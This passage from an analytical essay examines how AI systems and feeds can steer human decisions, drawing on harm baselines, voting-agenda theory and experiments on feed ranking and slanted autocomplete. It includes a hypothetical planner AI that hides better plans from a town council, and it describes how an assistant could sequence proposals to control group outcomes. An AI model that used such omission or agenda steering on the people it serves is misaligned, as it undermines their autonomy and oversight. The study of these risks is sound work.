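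Even under the full-disclosure baseline, the planner can bring the harm to zero by showing the council only the plan worth 10, which means the planner has still made the choice. A rule about results can require the planner to choose well for the town, but letting the council choose takes a rule about conduct, such as a duty to show every plan the council might reasonably prefer. That duty would have covered the original case under any baseline, though the planner could still suggest the order in which the council votes.

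Research on real decision aids uses the no-adviser baseline. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) study systems that narrow the possible answers to a shortlist and make people choose from it. They count harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist, and their method keeps the rate of such cases below a limit the user sets. Using data from two human-subject studies, they found that less harm came with lower accuracy. As with the town, their measure counts no harm when a person would have been wrong alone and the shortlist left out the right answer.

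Another recent definition also does not count the town as harmed. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends counterfactual harm to agents that repeatedly choose among many actions. It counts the people who are worse off under an action than they would be under an alternative that does less well on average. This protects a minority hurt by a generally good policy. But showing the best plan does better on average than showing the worst, so withholding the best plan is not a harm in this sense.

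### What the formulas leave out

Beckers and colleagues consider a driverless car that could halve a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash by driving at 80% of the speed limit. Most people would rather have the faster car, so the researchers allow an agent to treat such tiny probabilities as zero. That may be reasonable for driving, but an agent that rounded small effects down to zero would also ignore slight nudges to every voter that together can swing a close election.

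Adding up all the small harms is also a problem, because enough mild headaches would outweigh a death. Beckers and colleagues suggest an extra penalty when an identifiable group suffers much more than the average, but an effect spread evenly over a whole population never triggers that penalty.

Small effects can also build up over time, as when people rely on an adviser slightly more after every message. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences, one for each step and one for the total. It measures these shifts against how the preferences would have developed under a reference policy. That policy is another baseline, and which one is suitable depends on the person's culture and stage of life.

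The formulas also assume that U stays fixed, although an AI may change what people want. Suppose the planner spends a year praising the plan worth 6, until the council values it at 9 and the other two at no more than 7. The council has then lost 4 by its old preferences but nothing by its new ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that once an AI can shape preferences, what people buy or use is no longer independent evidence of their welfare. Always using the old preferences would be a poor solution, because outgrowing a bad habit with an AI's help would then count as a loss. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve and suggests that there may be no definitive answer.

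The formulas apply only to an action and its outcome, so they do not count power that an AI holds but does not use. If the planner shows all three plans every year, but nobody else in town can now draw up or check a plan, the harm is zero each year, yet the council is in the position of the slave with the kind master. The planner's good record does not settle what it would do in other circumstances. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that an observer can infer only approximately, from an AI's behaviour, how much harm the AI expects its decisions to do. One could count the chance of future misuse as an expected harm, but for a reliable planner that harm would be close to zero even if it gave up no power.

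### Counting lost autonomy as harm

An obvious repair is to count the loss of autonomy as a harm in itself. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for this loss, and recalls that slave owners in the American South defended slavery by pointing to slaves who were happy. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, is concerned with hidden influence, where a machine prompts a decision that people think is their own.

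In the town's case, the repair would subtract some amount *c* whenever the planner makes a choice that belongs to the council. Showing only the plan worth 6 then leaves the town with 6 − *c*, which is a harm even compared with having no adviser if *c* is more than 1. If no reward can make up for the loss, *c* has no upper limit, and showing only the best plan is a harm too. The repair can also cover the year of praise, and it even covers unused power if autonomy requires freedom from domination, as *When Autonomy Breaks* holds.

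*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes influence that works through framing, the order in which things come up, and warmth, as when a system presents one option as the caring one. It argues that a person's consent does not prove autonomy in such cases, so disclosure alone cannot solve the problem. An experiment by Salvi and colleagues supports this, as more than half of the book buyers chose a sponsored title even after a warning.

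The description also fits a good teacher, who decides which ideas come first, leaves out those that would only confuse, and hopes her pupils will come to love a subject they didn't choose. A doctor who knows a dozen treatments may mention two and say which one she would take. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the examples of parents who promise children rewards for eating vegetables and supermarkets that put fruit at eye level. If all of these carry the cost *c*, the rule forbids much of teaching, medicine and family life, and if *c* is unlimited, no amount of good can justify them.

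A defender of the repair might answer that teaching leaves pupils better able to choose for themselves, so they gain autonomy overall. This answer works for most teachers but is less convincing for the doctor, whose patient leaves with a prescription and no more medical knowledge than before.

The repair therefore needs a test of legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) offers one that distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in the usual way, except that manipulation must be deliberate. The doctor passes this test, but the planner might too. The planner said nothing false about the plan worth 6, and the council reasoned well about the one plan it saw. If the planner's training happened to favour that plan, the omission was not deliberate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to separate harmful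 manipulation from legitimate influence.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that each organisation write its own criteria for its setting and monitor its systems against them. This is practical because a tutor and a sales assistant need different criteria, but it would also let the planner's developer write the criteria for testing the planner.

Even with a good test of legitimacy, it would be unclear why the rule should mention harm. If influence counts as harmful only when it is illegitimate, the rule could simply forbid illegitimate influence. The law often uses harm to decide which influence is wrong instead. *Manipulation and the AI Act* explains that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only when somebody proves a further harm. If a court defined harm by manipulation and manipulation by harm, it could not establish either without first establishing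 the other.

### What a workable baseline would specify

A baseline that could deal with the town would have to settle several matters before anyone applied a formula.

1. Whom to compare the AI with. "No adviser" asks too little, and "full disclosure" is useless if the planner has found ten thousand plans. A better comparison is a competent adviser who has the same information and works only for the town.
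2. Which alternatives count. These must include what the AI could have said as well as what it could have done, and the people affected need a way to add to the list, as Bob did.
3. Whose preferences measure the result, and from what date.
4. Over what period and how many people to add up the effects. The starting point has to stay fixed, or a long series of acceptable steps can end somewhere unacceptable.
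5. Which kinds of influence the comparison adviser may use. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* suggests that the more an AI can shape preferences, the more it should have to show that people endorse the change on reflection, can contest it and can reverse it. Most teachers would pass, since their pupils also hear from other adults and can change their minds later.

By this standard the planner did a harm of 4, because an honest consultant would have shown the council the best plan. But strict protection can lower average welfare. In a simulation in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025), the best achievable average fell from 0.989 to 0.954 when the assistant was required to leave everyone better off than they would be alone.

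Somebody also has to set these terms. If the developer sets them, it can make almost any conduct count as harmless by choosing the right comparison. The council could set them before the planner starts work, but it would need to know what a good adviser would have shown it, and it wanted a planner partly because it did not know that.

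## Who chooses the options

The town's planner got its way by keeping two plans from the council. Someone who writes the agenda for a meeting can often get their way without hiding anything, because the outcome also depends on which questions people vote on and in what order. Political scientists call this person an agenda setter, and they have worked out fairly exactly how much an agenda setter can get from a committee. Researchers have recently begun to measure a looser version of this power over millions of people, through experiments on social media.

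### A fleet for a flying club

In 1977 Michael Levine and Charles Plott published a study of a vote in a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club was deciding how many aircraft to own and of what kinds. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet, and they designed the agenda to suit them. The agenda divided the decision into a series of questions, each of which split the remaining possible fleets into two groups. The members chose one group by majority vote, dropped the other and went on to the next question. The club ended up with the sort of fleet that Levine and Plott wanted.

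An invented club of 100 members shows how questions can do this. Forty members most want a fleet of small aircraft, 35 most want a fleet of large ones, and both groups rank a mixed fleet second. The other 25 rank a mixed fleet first and an all-large fleet last. The mixed fleet would beat the all-small fleet by 60 votes to 40 and the all-large fleet by 65 to 35. But it loses if the chair first asks whether all the aircraft should be of one type and everyone votes for the answer that keeps their favourite available. Seventy-five members say yes, which eliminates the mixed fleet, and small aircraft then beat large ones. If the chair had first asked whether the club should own any large aircraft, the mixed fleet would have won.

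The trick fails if people vote differently. Levine and Plott's model allowed for members who vote to keep their favourite option, members who vote to eliminate their least favourite, and members who pick the group that looks better on average. If everyone in the invented club votes to eliminate their least favourite, they all vote no on the question about one type, and the mixed fleet wins. An agenda setter therefore has to know how people vote as well as what they want.

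One meeting could not prove that the agenda had affected the choice, since the members might have chosen the same fleet if they had been asked different questions. So Levine and Plott ran laboratory experiments in which they knew what each volunteer preferred, because they paid volunteers different amounts for different group decisions. Groups with the same preferences but different agendas made different choices, mostly the ones the experimenters had planned. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision within some range of circumstances, though they did not know how wide that range was.

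Levine and Plott gained power over the other members, though the vote injured nobody. A no-worse-off rule would cover this case only if its baseline were the fleet that a neutral agenda would have produced, and it is hard to say which agenda is neutral. A rule also cannot rely on people to complain. *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* describes later experiments in which Plott and Merlob showed that a designer who decides which subcommittees exist, who chairs them and how they vote can steer a group towards his own preferences, even though the participants thought the process was fair.

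### Three voters who go round in circles

In the invented club, one fleet would have beaten each of the others in a straight vote. Sometimes no such option exists. Suppose three voters rank three options like this:

- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each voter's ranking is consistent. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the person who sets the order can make any of the three options win.

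| Option the setter wants | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

The setter holds the chosen option back until the rival most likely to beat it has lost. If the committee chose the order at random, each option would win a third of the time. A setter who can guarantee that A wins raises its chance by two-thirds, which is the setter's power over the outcome by Dahl's measure.

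Now suppose that all three options are better for everyone than the present situation. Every voter then gains whatever the setter does, so nobody is harmed compared with having no meeting. Changing the rule's baseline to what another order would have produced does not help much, because two of the three voters would always have done better under some other order. The rule must forbid all three results or none of them, and either way it does not determine who should set the order.

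This method wouldn't work on a single person with a settled ranking, because she would end up with her favourite whatever order she compared the options in. An assistant may only need to arrange the votes to steer a committee, but to steer her it has to leave something out, describe it badly or change what she wants.

### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that cases like the three voters with opposed rankings are close to the norm when options differ in more than one respect.

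Each possible combination of spending on schools and roads can be drawn as a point on a map. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. If the only issue were how much to spend on schools, the favourite of the voter in the middle would beat every other amount. With two issues, a point can be unbeatable only if every "median line" passes through it. A median line has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. These lines almost never all meet at one point, and when they do, moving a single voter's favourite slightly is usually enough to change that.

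By McKelvey's theorem, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other when no unbeatable point exists. A setter could start with a moderate budget and finish with an absurd one, and a majority would approve every step. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more general preferences and pointed out that the chain can end at a point that every voter likes less than some other available point.

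The theorem gives one person control of a real committee only if several conditions hold. The setter must know what everybody wants. At each step, the voters must vote for the option they prefer, however slightly, without thinking about later votes. The present situation must be one of the options in the first vote, and the setter must be free to make as many proposals as the chain requires, however far apart they are.

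### What limits the setter

Voters who look ahead are harder to steer, but only slightly in the three-voter case. Suppose the setter wants A and announces that B will face C and the winner will face A. The second voter sees that B would lose to A, which she likes least, so she votes for C, and C wins both votes. But the setter can instead announce that C will face A and the winner will face B. Everyone can see that C would then lose to B, so the first vote is effectively a choice between A and B, and A wins. The third voter has to vote against C, her favourite, to avoid getting B.

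Looking ahead protects voters more when there are many options. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measured how much, using the smallest circle that touches every median line, which is called the yolk. Its centre is roughly the middle of the electorate, and its radius, *r*, is a measure of how far the voters are from having an unbeatable option. If the present situation lies at a distance *d* from the centre, the most extreme result a setter can hope for depends on the rules:

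- With one vote, it lies no further out than d + 2r.
- With *k* votes, and voters who do not look ahead, the limit is d + 2kr.
- If the setter has to announce the whole agenda beforehand and the voters look ahead, it is d + 4r, however many votes there are.
- If the present situation enters the voting last, as British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires, it is d + 2r.

Feld and his co-authors expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion when there are many voters. If *r* is 1, a setter who wants to move from the centre to a point 20 units away needs at least ten votes, and her proposals would have to swing from one side of the map to the other in ever wider arcs. Requiring each proposal to resemble the last would make this much harder. Moving towards the centre is easier, since two votes are enough to reach any point nearer the centre if proposals may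 differ as much as the setter likes and the present situation enters the voting first.

This reassuring picture assumed that the setter fixes her proposals in advance. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a setter who waits for the result of each vote before choosing her next proposal. They find that she can get her favorite outcome, even when voters foresee everything she will do.

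Their example has four policies. The setter ranks them W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and Z is now in force. One voter ranks them Z, W, X, Y, another X, Y, Z, W, and the third Y, Z, W, X. Over three rounds, the setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and each proposal passes. Yet all three voters prefer Z, the original policy, to W, the final one.

The voters cannot simply refuse. If Z survived until the last round, the setter would propose Y, and the second and third voters would pass it. If the voters reject Y in the first round, the two remaining rounds lead to X. The first vote is therefore a choice between W and X, and the first and third voters prefer W. The voters face the same choice in the second and third rounds. No majority can promise to keep Z, because some majority always gains by breaking the promise.

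A no-worse-off rule would forbid this result, since every voter has lost. But it would also forbid Y, which two of the three voters want, because the first voter likes Z best. Taken strictly, the rule gives every voter a veto over every change, which would stop the setter but also prevent the committee from doing most of what it exists to do.

The result of Ali and colleagues requires that, for any policy other than the setter's favourite, she and a majority both prefer some other policy. This nearly always holds when policies differ in three or more respects. It also holds when a proposal can include payments to some voters, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule. An agenda setter can therefore strengthen her position by adding an unrelated issue or a little money to a simple question. She also needs a deadline, because the setter in the example can get no further than Y if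 the committee can reopen the matter without limit. This gives her a reason to invent a deadline where none exists.

A chat assistant is well placed to act as this kind of agenda setter. If a group asks it for one proposal at a time and reports how each was received, it can tailor the next proposal to that response, which a printed agenda cannot do.

A right to amend takes away the setter's monopoly on proposals. In the three-voter committee, whichever option is ahead, two voters prefer another and could now propose it. But the amendments could then go on for ever, and the outcome depends heavily on what stops them. Ali and colleagues cite earlier work in which proposers take turns and the last one is effectively a dictator. Members who can amend the agenda therefore also need a say in when the discussion closes.

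Institutions can also break up the circle. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers committees that vote on one attribute at a time, such as the schools budget and then the roads budget. The middle voter on each issue then tends to prevail, and the order of votes matters much less. This only works if the attributes are sensible. Voting on whether the aircraft should all be of one type eliminated the invented club's most popular fleet. Real legislatures also use many more kinds of agenda than the series of paired votes that theorists usually study. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* shows that agendas have more influence once these other kinds are allowed, even when people vote strategically.

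### Feeds that choose what people see

A social media feed determines which of thousands of posts a person sees first and which she never reaches. This is agenda control in the broader sense, though none of these theorems applies to it directly because there is no vote. It may change what people think is worth having an opinion about.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the social network X in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters of the 4,965 people in the main sample had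 been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They did not change party or come to dislike the other side more. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

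The researchers explain the difference mainly by which accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had switched it off again. If they had returned to the chronological feed at the end of the study, it would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it.

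This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not record, such as how much they like to be in control. The findings about switching on also come from only about 1,200 people, and the effects seem concentrated among Republicans and independents.

The algorithm's power over opinion on the Trump investigations was about 0.055 by Dahl's measure, compared with 0.34 for the instruction to persuade in the book experiment. The algorithm's effect on any one person was small, but it could still matter across an electorate. A rule against harm would not have forbidden the switch, because the switch made no significant difference to how satisfied people were with their lives.

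The study does not show that anybody at X intended the tilt. Earlier research found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The algorithm also looks conservative only by comparison with the chronological feed, since liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feeds too.

X's algorithm changes which posts appear in the feed as well as their order, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) tested the effect of order alone. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democracy. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, it moved such posts down for some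 users and up for others. Stanford University (2025) reports that the tool reordered a feed within seconds and removed nothing.

The 1,256 participants had agreed to let the researchers modify their feeds. Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about two points cooler. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the researchers compared this shift to the change that usually takes about three years in the United States. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "basically" could not notice the reordering.

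Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Many people took this as a sign that fears about feeds were exaggerated.

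The two later experiments weaken that conclusion without overturning it. The Meta study tested the effect of turning off an algorithm people were already used to, which did nothing on X either. It could not show how the algorithm had affected them when they first started using it. However, neither the Meta study nor Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on party loyalty, which suggests that a feed changes loosely held opinions more easily than long-held ones. The effect also depends on what the feed promotes. Piccardi and colleagues moved posts they expected to stir up hostility, and a company that wanted to influence its users could choose posts as carefully.

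### Whether people can leave

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) argues that a feed dominates its users even if they can switch the algorithm off or close their accounts. Hamilton relies on Pettit's account of domination, in which a doorkeeper can jam or conceal a door as well as close it. A feed conceals a door when it puts a post where nobody will scroll, and users have few ways to hold the company to account for this. Users may also change their behaviour even when nobody interferes with them. In Hamilton's example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements do not give away the surprise.

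The power in a feed belongs to whoever can change its algorithm. This answers a view Hamilton discusses, that an algorithm cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. In *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas (2025) describes this power as a relation between the people who develop and deploy a system and the people it affects, and recalls a comparison of the big technology companies' power to a loaded gun lying on a table. On Pettit's account, having such power is enough for domination, so it does not matter that nobody has shown that X's tilt was deliberate.

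This argument is weaker for individual users because they can leave. Someone who can switch feeds in a few seconds, without penalty, has some control over how the company influences her. The experiment on X suggests that she should use that control early, because the algorithm may already have changed whom she follows by the time she switches it off. Even then, if she followed an activist, she chose to do so and can unfollow the account. Not everyone who has come to like an account through a recommendation is under the recommender's power.

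The switch protects users less than it appears to, because the company decides whether to offer it, what the alternative contains and which feed is the default. If the company can remove the switch without consulting anyone, users have a choice only for as long as the company allows it.

Leaving X also doesn't change other people's feeds. A voter who has never used X still lives under the government its users help elect. If the algorithm sways enough of them, it affects her as much as anybody, and she has no account to close. The charge of domination is therefore more convincing when it concerns power over a whole electorate, and individual exit is a poor remedy.

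### What a rule on agendas would require

A rule about the setter's conduct could require open proposals, disclosed ranking and a second source of options.

Open proposals would let the people affected add options and questions. The flying club's members could have asked for a straight vote between fleets, and the town council could have asked for plans that its planner had not shown. They would also need a say over the timetable, or the agenda setter could close the discussion as soon as her own proposal was ahead. For a feed, the equivalent is letting users install a ranking that someone else designed. Piccardi and colleagues built one that worked in a few seconds without help from X, so the obstacle is not mainly technical.

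Disclosure is most useful before the choice. A committee that sees the whole agenda in advance can look ahead, and an agenda setter who must stick to the agenda she announced loses the advantage that Ali and colleagues describe. An assistant that advises a group could likewise be required to list the options it has found, and its reasons for their order, before it hears anyone's reaction to the first one.

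Disclosing how a feed works is less useful. X had published its source code a few months before the experiment, and the algorithm still changed people's opinions. Maas argues that making a system explainable does not by itself free anyone from the power of those who run it. Users would learn more from a plain account of results, such as how much more often each kind of post appears in the default feed than in the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues measured this by recording the first 100 posts that volunteers saw under each setting. The company could make the same comparison every month for all users, and an outside auditor could check the figures.

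A second source of options helps because people may learn from it what the first setter left out. In voting theory, competition between proposers also tends to pull results towards the middle. European law already requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling their users. But three-quarters of the people in the X experiment had been using the default feed, so an alternative that users have to look for may reach few of them. Asking new users to choose a feed when they join, before the algorithm can influence whom they follow, would probably do more good. A committee that relies on an AI for its options could get a second list from a system with a different owner, or from its own members before they see the AI's list.

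These duties would be absurd if they applied to everyone who ranks or selects options. A newspaper editor decides what goes on the front page, and a friend who recommends three restaurants has left out hundreds. There is also no neutral order to use instead, since a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and an alphabetical list favours names near the start of the alphabet. The duties make most sense where one setter serves a great many people, or where a group has no practical way to find options for itself. A flying club whose members can all read an aircraft catalogue needs little more than a right for members to propose a fleet at a meeting.

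## A writing assistant with a slant

Framing can influence a decision without removing or reordering options. Newspapers and campaigns have long framed issues for their readers. Email programs and word processors now offer to finish people's sentences, so whoever controls the suggestions can frame an issue while someone is writing her own opinion about it.

### Half a point on a five-point scale

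In the original experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that continued their text in grey whenever they paused, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. By Dahl's measure, the assistant's power over that answer was about 0.10, between those of X's feed algorithm and the book chatbot.

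Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments with 2,582 people, registering their plans in advance. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, as reported in Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had an assistant that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant. The people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker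 effect.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier to measure how much each person's changed. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In both cases, the opinions of people who used it moved towards its slant, while the control group's did not change.

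Few people noticed the slant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who were given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of the people whose views matched the slant noticed that the assistant was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views opposed it.

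### From a suggestion to an opinion

The proposed explanation is that a suggestion gives the writer a point she had not thought of, she adopts it as her own words, and she comes to believe what she has written.

There is good evidence that an AI's writing suggestions give writers points to consider. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their own writing sessions. The suggestions arrived during pauses when the writers would otherwise have been thinking, and the writers stopped to judge whether they agreed with them. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong".

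Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. This is probably partly because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, so someone who starts on addiction gets suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups is more reliable because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

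It is less clear how much of the assistant's text people need to accept for their opinions to shift. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the 2026 paper, found that people's essays moved towards the AI's position, as did their survey answers. But about 30% of those with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its text, and their opinions shifted too. People who refuse every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. A suggestion can also influence what people write even when they refuse it. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed disliked the assistant's rosy view of social media and wrote rebuttals, so its suggestions still determined their topic.

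The list of arguments was the most direct test of whether writing matters. It had a weaker effect than the assistant, so the arguments alone cannot explain all of the shift. But people saw the whole list before they started writing, while the suggestions came one at a time, when people were looking for something to say. A stricter test would show everyone the same suggestions at the same moments and let only half the people use them in their essays.

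The experiments did not isolate the last step, from writing something to believing it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, gave Dolan several possible reasons for it. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or infer their opinions from having written it. The suggested arguments may also be the easiest to recall when people take the survey. An effect that depends on recent memory would probably fade sooner than one that depends on what people think they believe.

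### Each suggestion is harmless

A rule against harm restricts little of this. In one example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant added that America should outlaw the death penalty because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That is a respectable argument, and the writer could reject it by typing something else. A rule against violence permits such suggestions, and a rule against making anyone worse off would forbid them only if thinking slightly better of standardised tests, for example, counted as a loss.

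A ban on manipulation does not clearly cover the case either. The assistant's suggestions need not contain anything false, and the writers judged each one for themselves, though they could not correct for arguments they never saw. The slant lies in the whole set of suggestions, so a rule against it would have to apply to the set. Jakesch and colleagues measured the slant by having people rate a sample of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions, and found that 86% supported the intended side. An auditor could test a commercial product the same way.

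The researchers, who stood in for a company, gained power here. They needed only a short instruction, which their software inserted into each user's text before sending it to the model. A rule against secretly instructing an assistant to favour one side of a public controversy would have covered all three experiments. It would not cover a model that picked up an unintended slant from its training data, although the company would still have power over its users, as X does through its feed.

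### Why warnings failed

In the second of the 2026 experiments, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight after they had finished writing. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Disclosure is an attractive remedy because it lets people protect themselves without anyone having to decide which opinions an assistant may favour, but it works only if people can discount an influence they know about.

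Other kinds of notice have failed too. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Support rose by nearly ten points out of 100 on average, and it made no significant difference whether people thought an AI or a human expert had written the argument. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it a little less, but left them about as sure they were in the right and no more willing to make amends.

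Warnings sometimes work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told some people that companies or others can prompt chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be selective. When a chatbot then argued with them about politics, their views shifted about half as much as those of people who weren't warned. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

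In both of these experiments, a chatbot argued openly with people, who could argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the people they warned wrote more and were more argumentative. An autocomplete suggestion finishes the writer's own sentence, so she has nobody to argue with. That may be why the warnings failed with autocomplete, but this is a guess, because the experiments also differed in their topics, models and wording. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions to work. But the banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment stayed on screen throughout the conversation and still made little difference.

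A successful warning can also do damage. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a chatbot instructed to be truthful tried to correct people's economic misconceptions. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who received the strongest warning. The researchers gave Democrats and Republicans opposite accounts of the same chatbot's bias, so a politician could presumably use such a message to discredit an honest assistant.

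A company could therefore fully meet a duty to disclose and still keep most of its power over what its users write and think. It might be better off, since it could answer complaints by saying that it had warned everybody. Disclosure is more useful to those who can refuse the tool altogether, such as a school choosing software for its pupils, because refusing it does not require anyone to resist suggestions while writing.

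### How much the experiments prove

The researchers chose a strong slant and measured opinions soon after people finished writing. Slants in real products are likely to be weaker, and it is uncertain whether they have any effect. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) detected no persuasive effect when models discussed policy without instructions to steer anyone. Covert slant may also have few opportunities in everyday use, because an assistant can slant an essay on fracking only if someone decides to write one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found few such opportunities with a chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

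The participants were also paid online workers, who may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. In the 2023 experiment, the assistant had more effect on the writing of people who hurried, but it still had a clear effect on those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. That would require the shift to last until election day and to change votes, neither of which the experiments measured. On the other hand, the experiments tested only one session, and people use these tools every day.

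Ordinary assistants can misrepresent their users' opinions even without a planted slant. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), British adults wrote paragraphs about politics and were then asked to edit an AI's version until it reflected their views. They left it unchanged in 77% of cases. Readers who did not know an AI was involved thought the writers of the AI versions held more extreme opinions, by about 4.5 points out of 100, and were more confident. Most writers had said they did not want to seem more extreme. Warning another group about such effects did not make them edit more.

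### What neutral suggestions would be

A rule requiring neutral suggestions could mean several things, such as an equal number of suggestions for each side. In the 2023 experiment, people who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%, but they were almost evenly split in the survey. An assistant that gave both sides equal space would have matched their survey answers but made their essays more favourable to social media. Even a balanced assistant has to choose which arguments to offer. On the death penalty, it could offer one argument from each side about cost, or one from each side about wrongful convictions and deterrence, and these would produce different essays.

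Another standard is faithfulness to the writer. This suits people who know what they think, including someone who wants help making a one-sided case, which a rule requiring balance might forbid. But it is hard to achieve. Röttger and colleagues found that instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. The exaggeration fell by more than half when they generated several drafts and picked the one predicted to distort the position least, but writers then preferred the AI's version to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. A company that wants people to like its product has little reason to do this. Faithfulness also gives no guidance when the writer has not made up her mind, and a slant may affect her most.

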